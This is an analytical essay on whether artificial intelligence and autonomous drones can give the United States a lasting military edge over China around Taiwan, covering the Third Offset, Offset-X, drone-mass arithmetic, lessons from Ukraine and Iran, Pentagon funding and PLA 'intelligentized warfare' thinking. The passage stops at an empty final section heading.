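# Can AI give the United States a lasting military offset over China?

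## The proposals: from the Third Offset of 2014 to Offset-X

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage with a technological and organisational lead, instead of matching the size of its forces. The United States tried this twice against the Soviet Union, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Since 2014, a fairly small group of Pentagon officials and the think tanks they move in and out of has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) can give the country a similar lead over China. They worry most about a war over Taiwan, the self-governed island about a hundred miles off the Chinese coast that Beijing claims as its own.

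Whether they are right depends on how large the lead would be in an actual fight, how long China would need to match it, whether China could blunt it without matching it, and whether it would help deter a war over Taiwan. China might blunt the lead with a cheap counter, as a jammer can be used against a remotely piloted drone. Deterring a war would mean persuading Chinese leaders beforehand that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

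### The first two offsets

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main European allies. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force in Europe would cripple the economy, so his administration threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. As the Soviets built more nuclear weapons of their own, including some that could survive an attack, the threat to start a nuclear war over anything less than a major assault became less credible. President John F. Kennedy moved to a policy of "flexible response" in the early 1960s, after the nuclear lead had been useful for about a decade.

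By the mid-1970s the Soviets were catching up in nuclear weapons and still had the larger army. They planned to attack in waves, with later waves advancing through any gap the first one made. American planners set out to destroy the later waves far behind the front, using better sensors to find them, command networks to pass on their locations, and accurate weapons to hit them. In 1991 an American-led coalition used much of this equipment to beat Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, within six weeks. Pentagon leaders judged that China and Russia had reached parity in guided weapons by 2014, so the American lead lasted more than twenty years.

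Both episodes look tidier in hindsight. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study written for the Pentagon's historians, that nobody in Eisenhower's day spoke of a First Offset. Later advocates supplied the name. The study also cautions that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either strategy, so it is hard to know how well the technology would have worked against the army it was meant to counter. The war in Iraq is a poor substitute for that test, because researchers later attributed part of the result to the Iraqi army's weakness and the coalition's logistics and leadership. The Cold War does show that a technological lead can last ten or twenty years, but whether those leads kept the peace is a matter of belief.

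### China's missiles and the problem of 2014

While American forces fought insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), bought large numbers of guided missiles, including ballistic and cruise missiles that can hit ships. The PLA also acquired anti-satellite weapons, new submarines, and air defences that threatened aircraft hundreds of miles from the coast. The Pentagon calls this mix "anti-access/area denial". Geography added to the problem, because in a war over Taiwan China would fight from its own bases, while the United States would have to bring ships and aircraft across the Pacific and keep them supplied under fire. Unlike the Soviet threat, which had been one of numbers, this one made it hard for American forces to reach the fight at all. Greg Grant, a Pentagon aide, told Gentile and colleagues in an interview that around 2014 the regional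 commands, especially the one for the Pacific, were suggesting that they lacked the basic tools to fight China.

Commercial firms now produced most of the new technology, another difference from the Cold War, when government laboratories and defence contractors had done so. This matters for how long a lead can last, because those firms had Chinese suppliers, factories and customers. When the PLA tested its J-20 stealth fighter in early 2011, during a visit by the American defence secretary, the cockpit in photographs looked suspiciously like that of the American F-22. One official later told the RAND historians that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in the car with us".

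### Work's argument

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, was running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when he and his colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* in January 2014. They argued that the American near-monopoly on guided weapons was ending and that planners should prepare for the next kind of war, which they expected to involve sensors everywhere, electric weapons, and uncrewed and autonomous machines on land, at sea and in the air. They feared that the Pentagon's slow bureaucracy would let rivals prepare for it first.

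The case for the proposal rested less on an existing American advantage than on the danger of another country getting ahead. An article on the defence site War on the Rocks introducing the report credited the United States with only "a small lead" in robotics, and predicted that the robotics revolution would happen whether or not the country moved first. CNAS counted at least 75 countries investing in uncrewed systems, as Malykhina (2014) reported in *Prepare For Robotic Warfare, Warns CNAS*.

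Work became deputy secretary of defence in May 2014. On 15 November his superior, Chuck Hagel, signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and said in a speech that he expected it to grow into a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy". Hagel named no particular technology as the source of the new lead. Work usually did, and it was AI and autonomy. In a speech at CNAS in December 2015 he listed five building blocks:

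- machines that learn from large volumes of data
- human-machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person to decide
- machine assistance for people carrying out operations
- combat teaming between crewed and uncrewed platforms
- semi-autonomous weapons, networked and hardened against cyberattack

The proposals all emphasize speed. Modern sensors collect far more data than analysts can look at. If software sorts it, commanders understand the battle sooner than the enemy does and can strike while the target is still there. Defense One reported in *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* that Work compared the result to Iron Man rather than the Terminator, because the person stays in control and the machine makes the person more capable.

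A small project from the period shows what teaming can mean. Navy SEALs were losing the first man through the door on raids. They asked for better body armour, which proved impractical. Engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead built a small drone that could map a room with lasers and find the people in it. The team then developed a tactic in which one drone blew open the door and another flew in to scan the room before any SEAL entered. The contract cost $1.5 million and, according to the official in charge, delivered the technology within a few months. The invention was useful, but it would not be hard for China to copy.

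The early objection to the Third Offset was that "fast followers" would let America pay for the experiments and then adopt whatever worked. Work's own favourite example seems to support this objection. Between the world wars, he said, everyone had radios and aeroplanes, but only the Germans combined them into Blitzkrieg. The other powers then copied it, and by 1944 they were doing it better than the Germans.

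He answered that hardware is the easy part to copy. Technology "is never, never the final answer", he told the RAND historians; an armed force also has to build new ways of fighting and organising around it. In the 2015 speech he also argued that authoritarian governments distrust their subordinates and will therefore drift towards full automation, while American troops who grew up with computers will get more out of working alongside machines. If he is right, China could obtain the same drone and still use it less well.

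This may be true, but nobody has tested it, and the American record is mixed. In the 1950s the US Army redesigned its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, but the new design relied on equipment the Army did not yet have and gave commanders too many subordinate units. The Army went back to more conventional divisions within a few years. Work himself co-wrote a 2019 study of how China had carried out its own offset.

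### What the Pentagon built

Under Hagel and his successor Ashton Carter, Work set up a panel of senior officials that met every quarter and a working group, known as the Breakfast Club, of colonels and their civilian equivalents. He funded wargames, hoping that officers who played them would discover the need for new technology themselves. He also wanted a deliberate policy on which capabilities to reveal to deter an enemy and which to hide for use in war. This part of the plan has the clearest link to Taiwan, because a weapon can deter Beijing only if Beijing knows about it.

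Three other bodies did more of the practical work. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had founded in 2012, found new uses for old equipment, such as turning the SM-6 air-defence missile into one that can also sink ships. Its budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, still a tiny share of Pentagon spending. The Defense Innovation Unit opened in Silicon Valley to buy commercial technology, and learned to sign contracts in about 60 days. Project Maven, which Work announced in April 2017, used AI to sort drone video for operations against the Islamic State. Google worked on it until its employees protested, and the company's reluctance to continue hurt a strategy that depended on commercial firms.

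The armed services were also wary. Some of the people Gentile and colleagues interviewed said the services feared having to cut brigades, squadrons and ships to fund the new technology. Work and his allies deliberately kept their projects small because they thought a multibillion-dollar proposal would be rejected immediately. This was probably good bureaucratic judgement, but it also meant the effort bought little.

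The Third Offset faded after 2017. James Mattis, the next defence secretary, agreed with many of its ideas but saw it as a way to obtain capabilities, not as a strategy. Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel once, and it last met in mid-2018.

Gentile and colleagues judge the Third Offset on three measures. They conclude that it did not offset Chinese and Russian capabilities in the short time it lasted, and in 2020 they thought it was too early to say whether it ever would. They count it a success in getting its ideas into official policy, because the National Defense Strategy of 2018 treated China and Russia as strategic competitors and gave AI and autonomy a prominent place. They also count it a success in bringing the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer together.

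The two favourable verdicts deserve somewhat less weight because, as the historians acknowledge, they rely heavily on interviews with people who ran the effort. Those people had a strong incentive to see the 2018 strategy as their own work. More importantly, changing a policy document does not amount to gaining a military lead. The Third Offset produced no demonstrable gain in its first four years on the only measure that concerns the balance of forces with China.

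### Offset-X

Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the military could lose its technical advantage within a decade if it did not adopt AI faster, and called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Its president, Ylli Bajraktari, had been one of Work's Pentagon aides, and Work sits on its board of advisers.

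SCSP published its own offset strategy, Offset-X, in 2022, with four pillars. Forces should spread out into small networked units that can keep fighting when cut off, because the PLA plans to win by wrecking the networks that hold American forces together. People and machines should work in teams. The military should have better software than its enemies and update it faster. Its sensors, communications, weapons and supply lines should keep working under attack. In a short statement of the plan, SCSP also proposed to turn China's "oppressive domestic political control" into an American advantage and to give junior leaders more authority, which is close to what Work argued in 2015.

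The revised version, *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), came out in September 2025 and is built on a triad of sensing, AI and autonomy. Plentiful sensors let commanders see more than the enemy does, AI helps them decide sooner, and large numbers of autonomous machines carry out the attack. The paper illustrates sensing and AI with a scenario in which missiles fly at an American carrier group while others threaten an army battery ashore. Today each unit would largely defend itself. Under the proposal, satellites and radars would feed a single network, software would rank the threats and propose which ship, fighter or battery should deal with each one, and commanders would approve or change the plan within moments.

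Autonomy is meant to let American forces field more weapons. They rely on what the Pentagon calls "exquisite" platforms, such as stealth fighters, which are highly capable but expensive and bought in small quantities. Lyons and colleagues want many more "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose a lot of them.

They explain why with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. Chinese cyberattacks disrupt ports and supply hubs, and Chinese missiles and drones reach bases that Americans had thought safe. Lost F-35s, submarines and bombers cannot be replaced during the war. American drones stationed in advance are effective in the first days but then run out, while Chinese factories keep producing. Front-line troops report software faults and wait weeks for fixes.

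Throughout the story, American companies lead the world in AI, but their lead makes no difference because the military has not absorbed what they make. That is an odd story for advocates of an AI offset to tell, although a story written to support a set of recommendations is not evidence that the recommendations would work.

Most of the proposed reforms therefore concern money and organisation:

- a flexible innovation fund of at least 1 per cent of the defence budget, which would be close to $10 billion a year
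- at least 20 per cent of each service's procurement budget for technologies that are still improving quickly
- weapons designed for fast, cheap production instead of decades of service
- a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command to design future forces and help acquire their equipment
- a separate corps and command for digital warfare

To deter China, Lyons and colleagues would keep large numbers of cheap autonomous craft near Chinese forces all the time, instead of sending expensive ships on brief visits. They accept that this raises the risk of an accident or miscalculation, but think the practice and the constant presence are worth that risk.

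Two of their concessions matter more than any of the reforms. One is that many technological innovations "no longer bestow lengthy or enduring advantages" and need continuous updating. This gives up much of what made the earlier offsets attractive, since stealth and guided weapons, once built, gave an advantage for decades. A lead that expires within months has to be won repeatedly, and the side that buys, learns and repairs faster wins it. By SCSP's own account, the Pentagon does these things badly.

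The other is that the battlefield is now "largely defensive dominant". Drones and sensors make it very hard to gather a large force without being seen and hit. A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan would have to cross open water in full view, which should help deterrence even if America has no lead. But American ships and aircraft coming to the island's aid would also be moving towards a well-armed defender, and the SCSP team admits that aircraft carriers cannot hide.

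### Scharre's verdict

Paul Scharre contributed to Work and Brimley's report and directed the CNAS programme that grew out of it. In his 2015 Senate testimony, *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, he said that even a small edge in capability could lead to dramatically different outcomes. In *Losing the War of the Future*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, he concluded that an offset strategy will not work this time because the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one.

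His reasons are about how the technology spreads. Cheap drones use parts from a commercial market that a Chinese company dominates. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese firms train them on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Because AI is a commercial product, it reaches other countries faster than any military can learn to use it.

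Scharre agrees with Work that how a military uses its technology matters. The great powers of the 1930s all had tanks and aircraft, but some used them better than others. He cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the gap in military technology between the two sides averaged less than three years. So Scharre still wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, and thinks Washington can give it more time to do so by restricting chip exports, cracking down on distillation and having companies hold back their most dangerous models. He hopes these measures could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. That would still be much shorter than the nuclear lead of the 1950s, which lasted about ten years, or the lead in guided weapons, which lasted more than twenty.

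## Cheap drones: whether AI favours numbers, defence and fast followers

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave an earlier, more general version of Scharre's warning that AI reaches other countries before armies learn to use it. His starting point was that AI is an enabler, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. It can steer a machine, sort images or help a commander plan, and civilians and soldiers often need the same software. For example, an algorithm that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as one that picks out vehicles in drone video.

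Civilian customers pay for most of the innovation, so the products reach many countries at about the same time, and the first armed force to use them is unlikely to stay ahead for long. Stealth technology, by contrast, had no civilian market, and rivals could not simply buy it.

Horowitz also wrote that this argument would fail if the most important military uses of AI had no civilian counterpart, or if computing power became so expensive that only the richest states could afford it. Either condition would help the United States and China move further ahead of other countries, but would do much less to help the United States move ahead of China.

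His adoption capacity theory also covers what an armed force must do to use an innovation. How quickly the innovation spreads depends partly on cost, meaning the price of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial. It also depends on how much the innovation disrupts what the force sees as its main job, or threatens its leaders, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive spreads slowly, and a country that masters it can expect a lasting lead. The aircraft carrier was one such innovation. The British navy invented it in 1918 but thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and overtook the British.

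Almost anyone can buy cheap drones, so their price won't stop rivals from catching up. But using them well requires large changes in training, command and careers, and a force that makes those changes first could still gain some advantage. This reassured Work, who thought American forces would reorganise better than Chinese ones. Horowitz, however, argued that armed forces find disruptive change hardest to justify when they believe they are already the best.

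### Precise mass

Horowitz later coined the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. For most of the last century, commanders had to choose between numbers and accuracy. Shells and unguided bombs were cheap but mostly missed, while cruise missiles usually hit but cost a million dollars or more.

Drone guidance that uses AI is mostly old technology, but it has become much cheaper. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that American weapons have recognised targets and steered themselves through the last stretch of flight for decades. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target, and the drone carries on towards it alone if jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate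 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit can now send one or two drones for each one that gets through, instead of five to ten, although the strikes are still not very precise.

None of this requires a frontier model, one of the large general-purpose systems in which American companies lead. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls, argues that a small specialised model that makes a cheap drone deadlier can matter more in a great-power war than a far more powerful model doing something harmless. American chips have also reached adversaries. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors, which can run AI on board a drone, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

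### The arithmetic of numbers

If accurate weapons are cheap, numbers matter more, and a formula from the First World War gives a rough estimate of how much more. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, considered a fight in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. Extra units then help in two ways, because they fire more shots and give the enemy more targets to destroy. Under his "square law", a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

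*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), applies the law to air combat. Its example, which ScienceBlog recounts in *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, pits 300 superb autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one edge in lethality against 950 simpler ones. If B is the number of superb fighters and R is the number of simple ones, the simple force loses aircraft at a rate proportional to 9B, and the superb force at a rate proportional to R. The value of 9B² − R² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. At the start, 9 × 300² is 810,000 and 950² is 902,500, so the simple force is stronger. When the last superb fighter falls, about 304 simple ones are still flying, the square root of the difference between those two figures.

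The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND team suspects that this is about the largest edge anyone can get against a sophisticated enemy. Even so, the simple aircraft win only narrowly in the example. If there were 900 of them, the battle would be a draw, and if the edge were eleven to one, the 300 would win.

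AI can lower the cost of getting those numbers. A robotic fighter needs no pilot, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 stealth fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

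Other figures are less favourable. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites an estimate by Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, of $25 million to $30 million for one robotic wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter. An F-35 costs about $80 million, which would buy about three wingmen, the ratio at which a nine-to-one edge produces a draw. A few costly additions to each wingman would wipe out the gain. The J-20 comparison also assumes that China keeps building crewed fighters while America builds robots, but China could build robots too.

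The law holds only under conditions that a Pacific war would often not meet. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) explains that the law describes two isolated forces in a direct-fire fight without reinforcements, and that it ignores weather, equipment failures, intelligence and luck. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, strength becomes quality times numbers, without the square, and the superb force wins easily with a strength of 2,700 against 950. Lanchester also assumed continuous fire, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes, but a stealth fighter carries perhaps half a dozen missiles and then has to go home for more, which helps the larger force.

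Weapon range matters too. In the swarm simulations of *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), equipping defending drones with weapons that fell short of a critical range had the same effect as making the attack 10 to 100 times larger.

Distance weakens the example even more. If the 950 simple aircraft have to arrive in two waves of 475, the 300 superb fighters destroy the first wave and have about 255 left, then destroy the second and finish with about 200. Under the square law, a side is at a disadvantage when its forces arrive separately, and around Taiwan that would probably be the American side, which has to cross the Pacific.

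There is also an old argument for quality that Lanchester's equations miss because they count only losses. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* calls it "virtual attrition". An enemy that fears a superior weapon flies lower, adds escorts or stays further away, and so becomes less effective even if it loses no aircraft.

### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that numbers matter. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses roughly 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, and most cost less than $1,000. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides.

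AI plays a smaller part in this than the figures might suggest. Every drone system still needs at least one human pilot, and often a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. In January 2026 even the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". The war has provided far more evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones.

Neither side in Ukraine has held a technical lead for long. When jammers began cutting radio links, both sides started to control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. Senior Ukrainians at first resisted these drones as too low-tech, and Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame their doubts. Ukraine has since cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article,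 argues that any American superiority would shrink over the course of a war against rivals who adapt and produce faster.

American forces also had to defend against cheap drones in the 2026 war with Iran. Iran's Shahed attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one Patriot at each Shahed spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. This comparison slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the drone may be heading for something worth far more than the interceptor. But interceptors also run out. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that the year's operations had exposed the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks. Interceptor drones, which Ukrainian firms now build for a few thousand dollars each, are a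 much better defence against Shaheds.

Missiles were a danger as well as cheap drones. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth about $300 million, leaving 15 in the fleet, and struck five refuelling tankers. China has many more missiles than Iran, and its missiles are better.

The war also produced an American success with low-cost drones. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The company's engineers had copied Iran's Shahed, so the United States was the fast follower here.

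### Who would be the defender around Taiwan

T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, has long argued that cheap autonomy favours the defender. An attacker has to move, and moving ships and vehicles give off heat, noise and radio signals that cheap sensors can detect. A defender can keep drones and missiles in ordinary shipping containers and launch them when the attacker comes within range. If the drones navigate on their own, the defender has no radio link to protect.

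Ukraine's experience at sea supports him. With almost no navy left, it used missiles and uncrewed boats to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. A Chinese invasion fleet would make a similar target, and American commanders have talked of turning the waters around Taiwan into an "unmanned hellscape". China could not protect its fleet from these drones simply by having its own, so the United States has good reason to buy them whether or not it leads in AI.

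The same logic works against American ships coming to the island's relief, as SCSP conceded. It also gives Beijing a reason to prefer a blockade, in which Taiwan or its friends would have to be the side that moves. Geography also limits the smallest drones. An FPV drone that flies ten or fifteen miles can attack landing craft near the beach but cannot reach a port a hundred miles away. Ukraine receives parts by road and rail through Poland, whereas Taiwan would have to fight largely with what it had stored before the fighting started.

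Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, doubts that Western forces should copy Ukraine's reliance on drones. He argues that Ukraine leaned on them because it was short of artillery shells, soldiers and air power. Russian troops have had years of practice in stopping small drones, so an alliance that replaced its aircraft and heavy weapons with small drones would be fighting in the way Russia is best prepared to counter. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the views of the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who also draws a limited lesson, that drones have revolutionised the close fight along a static front of some 600 miles.

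Bronk's argument about small drones is persuasive, and it is even stronger for the Pacific, where there would be no such front. It is weaker for larger robotic aircraft and boats that have the range to cross the strait. But those cost much more, so the United States could not buy them in numbers close to Ukraine's.

### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon has already tried to field weapons in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, described mass as China's biggest advantage and announced the Replicator initiative to counter it. CSET's *Replicator* gives the goal as several thousand autonomous systems, in multiple domains and inexpensive enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that had struggled against Russian jamming and cost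 roughly $100,000 each.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Hicks had used the armed services' existing funds because she thought a separate budget would cause delays. But the services insisted on their existing contracting methods, and a committee drawn from them selected the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its warhead. American industry could not produce many drones anyway, and the units that received them got no new doctrine for using them.

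The Pentagon then folded the effort into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), for which the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027. The request depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. According to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026), none of the congressional spending bills includes the $350 billion the administration sought through reconciliation, so they leave out the $54.6 billion. Defense One reported that Senator Susan Collins had warned of a "terrible risk" in relying on the procedure.

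Appropriators did put some money for the group into their regular bills. The House Appropriations Committee provided $1 billion, less than 2 per cent of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists an additional $3 billion, spread across the services. The same Senate bill adds about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s. These are committee bills, and Congress could still pass a reconciliation package or settle on another figure. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants to permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, though its bill can only authorise spending, not provide the money.

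The senators had a plausible reason for their reluctance. They argued that capacity comes from steady annual funding rather than one-time payments. Steckler similarly fears that a sudden large increase in funding would push the Pentagon into buying immature drones or more of the expensive systems it already knows. Still, a plan to match China's numbers looks weak when its funding can shrink by more than 90% between the request and the committee bills.

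### What stands in the way

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The technical problem is worst for the cheapest drones. The best object-detection software that fits on a small device performs roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory version, and better sensors add weight and drain batteries. Larger aircraft can carry the necessary computers. He therefore expects many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer autonomous ones, well short of the large autonomous force that Offset-X calls for.

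His best evidence about culture comes from Army aviation, where he served. In Iraq in 2006, pairing Apache helicopters with drones raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to the brigade's commander. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs permanent, using the ageing Shadow drone. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the scheme, which continued until 2025.

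The Army had treated drones as scouts for helicopters, much as the Royal Navy once treated carrier aircraft as spotters for battleships. One programme cannot represent the whole military, but this one fits Horowitz's theory well. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the Pentagon must keep changing its culture to benefit from drones.

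Industry may be harder to fix than culture. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market and more than 80 per cent of the world's, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. That is surely an extreme case, but higher wages also raise American costs. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. When the Pentagon ran a contest for cheap drones, a Ukrainian design won by more than ten points. *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI, concludes that if machines do most of the fighting, China is the country best placed to build them by the million.

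Some delays for testing are worth keeping. A soldier in Ukraine can throw away a cheap drone that fails, but a faulty autonomous weapon may kill the wrong people, and units that distrust a system will not use it. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, an American warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. More testing might have reassured him, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

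Steckler thinks a full-scale war with China would remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles. The United States would still need time to obtain batteries and motors made outside China and to train units with the new weapons. Beijing would decide whether to invade before any such mobilisation, so only drones already stored within reach of the strait could influence that decision.

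## China's "intelligentized warfare" and how far the PLA has got

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and the armed forces, told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system". The quotations come from the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Xi added that combat capability remains the test of modernisation. That capability is hard to judge because the PLA last fought a major war in 1979.

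### Three stages, and two different aims

The PLA divides its modernisation into three stages, which Xi listed in order in 2020. Mechanisation means acquiring ships, aircraft and tanks that match those of other major powers in quality and number. Informatisation links them through networks and digitises what their sensors pick up. Intelligentization adds AI, because a networked force collects more data than its staff can sort. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), explains that each stage builds on the one before. If the sensors and networks are poor, AI has little data to work with.

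Chinese writers mix the aims of matching the United States and overtaking it, which require different approaches. The official goal is a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, and China could get most of the way to matching the United States by copying what works. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wants China to overtake, with intelligentization opening "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". The hope is that a new kind of warfare will make the leader's old equipment much less valuable, so a latecomer can start nearly level.

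Many Chinese specialists share this hope but doubt that China is close to fulfilling it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 59 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These specialists saw a unique chance to catch up with or pass the United States, but many also worried that the PLA was behind. In a war over Taiwan, though, China would only need to make American intervention too damaging, not overtake the United States.

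### What Chinese officers expect AI to do

The most ambitious claims concern command. In the August 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian of the Army Engineering University wrote that the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data, display the battle in real time, let algorithms draw up the best plans and automate decisions as events unfold. In the same journal, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology gave commanders a larger role, with software helping them digest information and form their own plans. Sizov (2026) summarised both articles in a Ukrainian-language report, *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars*.

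Two officers from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, have described how this might work in a strike. Planners normally assign a target to a particular aircraft or missile battery in advance. In the officers' scheme, software publishes a live list of targets, estimates the damage each available weapon would do, and assigns weapons to targets, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers. The scheme resembles SCSP's scenario for defending a carrier group, except that SCSP has commanders approve the plan and the Chinese officers want the software to complete the attack by itself.

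PLA writers hope to overwhelm defences with unmanned systems. Major General Zeng Haiqing imagines cheap drones in the air, on land and under water that divide up the work and attack together. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to equal crewed ones in number and eventually to do most of the fighting. In January 2026 state television reported that the university had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Flying drones in formation in a research test is much easier than doing so over the Taiwan Strait with their radio links jammed.

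The PLA also plans to fight in the "cognitive domain", meaning the beliefs, emotions and reasoning that shape an enemy's decisions. Zhu considers this domain the core of advanced combat power, and wants AI to help the PLA stay ahead in awareness, command and psychological warfare. A fake video of Taiwan's president announcing a surrender would be a crude example of AI's use in psychological warfare.

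In November 2026 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, published a more careful account, *Grasping the Features of the Intelligentized Evolution of Combat Systems* (translated from the Chinese title). Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) expect AI first to improve parts of the existing force, then to change how the force is organised, and finally to let its systems learn and adapt on their own. They expect people to move from approving each action to supervising, and perhaps out of the loop altogether, but insist that humans must set the rules and keep final control. They warn about models that nobody can explain, poisoned training data, and failures that spread through a network.

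They also write that no advantage fixed in advance will last, and that the side whose systems improve faster will pull further ahead the longer a war goes on. SCSP concedes nearly the same point in Offset-X.

### Work's reading of Chinese policy

Robert Work thinks China has been running an offset strategy of its own since the 1990s. He and Greg Grant, his former Pentagon aide, make the case in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). The 1991 Gulf War showed the PLA what guided weapons could do. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan, and China could not track them. By 2015, Chinese defence spending had risen by at least 620 per cent in real terms.

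Work and Grant describe a plan with three phases, in which China competes first from technological inferiority, then from rough parity and finally from superiority. They list five lines of effort:

- industrial espionage, and closer ties between civilian and military industry
- "systems destruction" attacks on the networks that hold American forces together
- long-range missiles, so that China can strike effectively first
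- secret weapons kept back to surprise the enemy in war
- world leadership in AI, turned to military use

They acknowledge that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, and Work had an obvious reason to interpret those aims as an offset strategy. The part about missiles is still convincing, because China built them and they caused the problem that the Third Offset was meant to solve. The part about AI was still an ambition in 2019. But if missiles already keep American ships at a distance, Beijing doesn't need the lead in AI that Washington is counting on.

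### What the procurement records show

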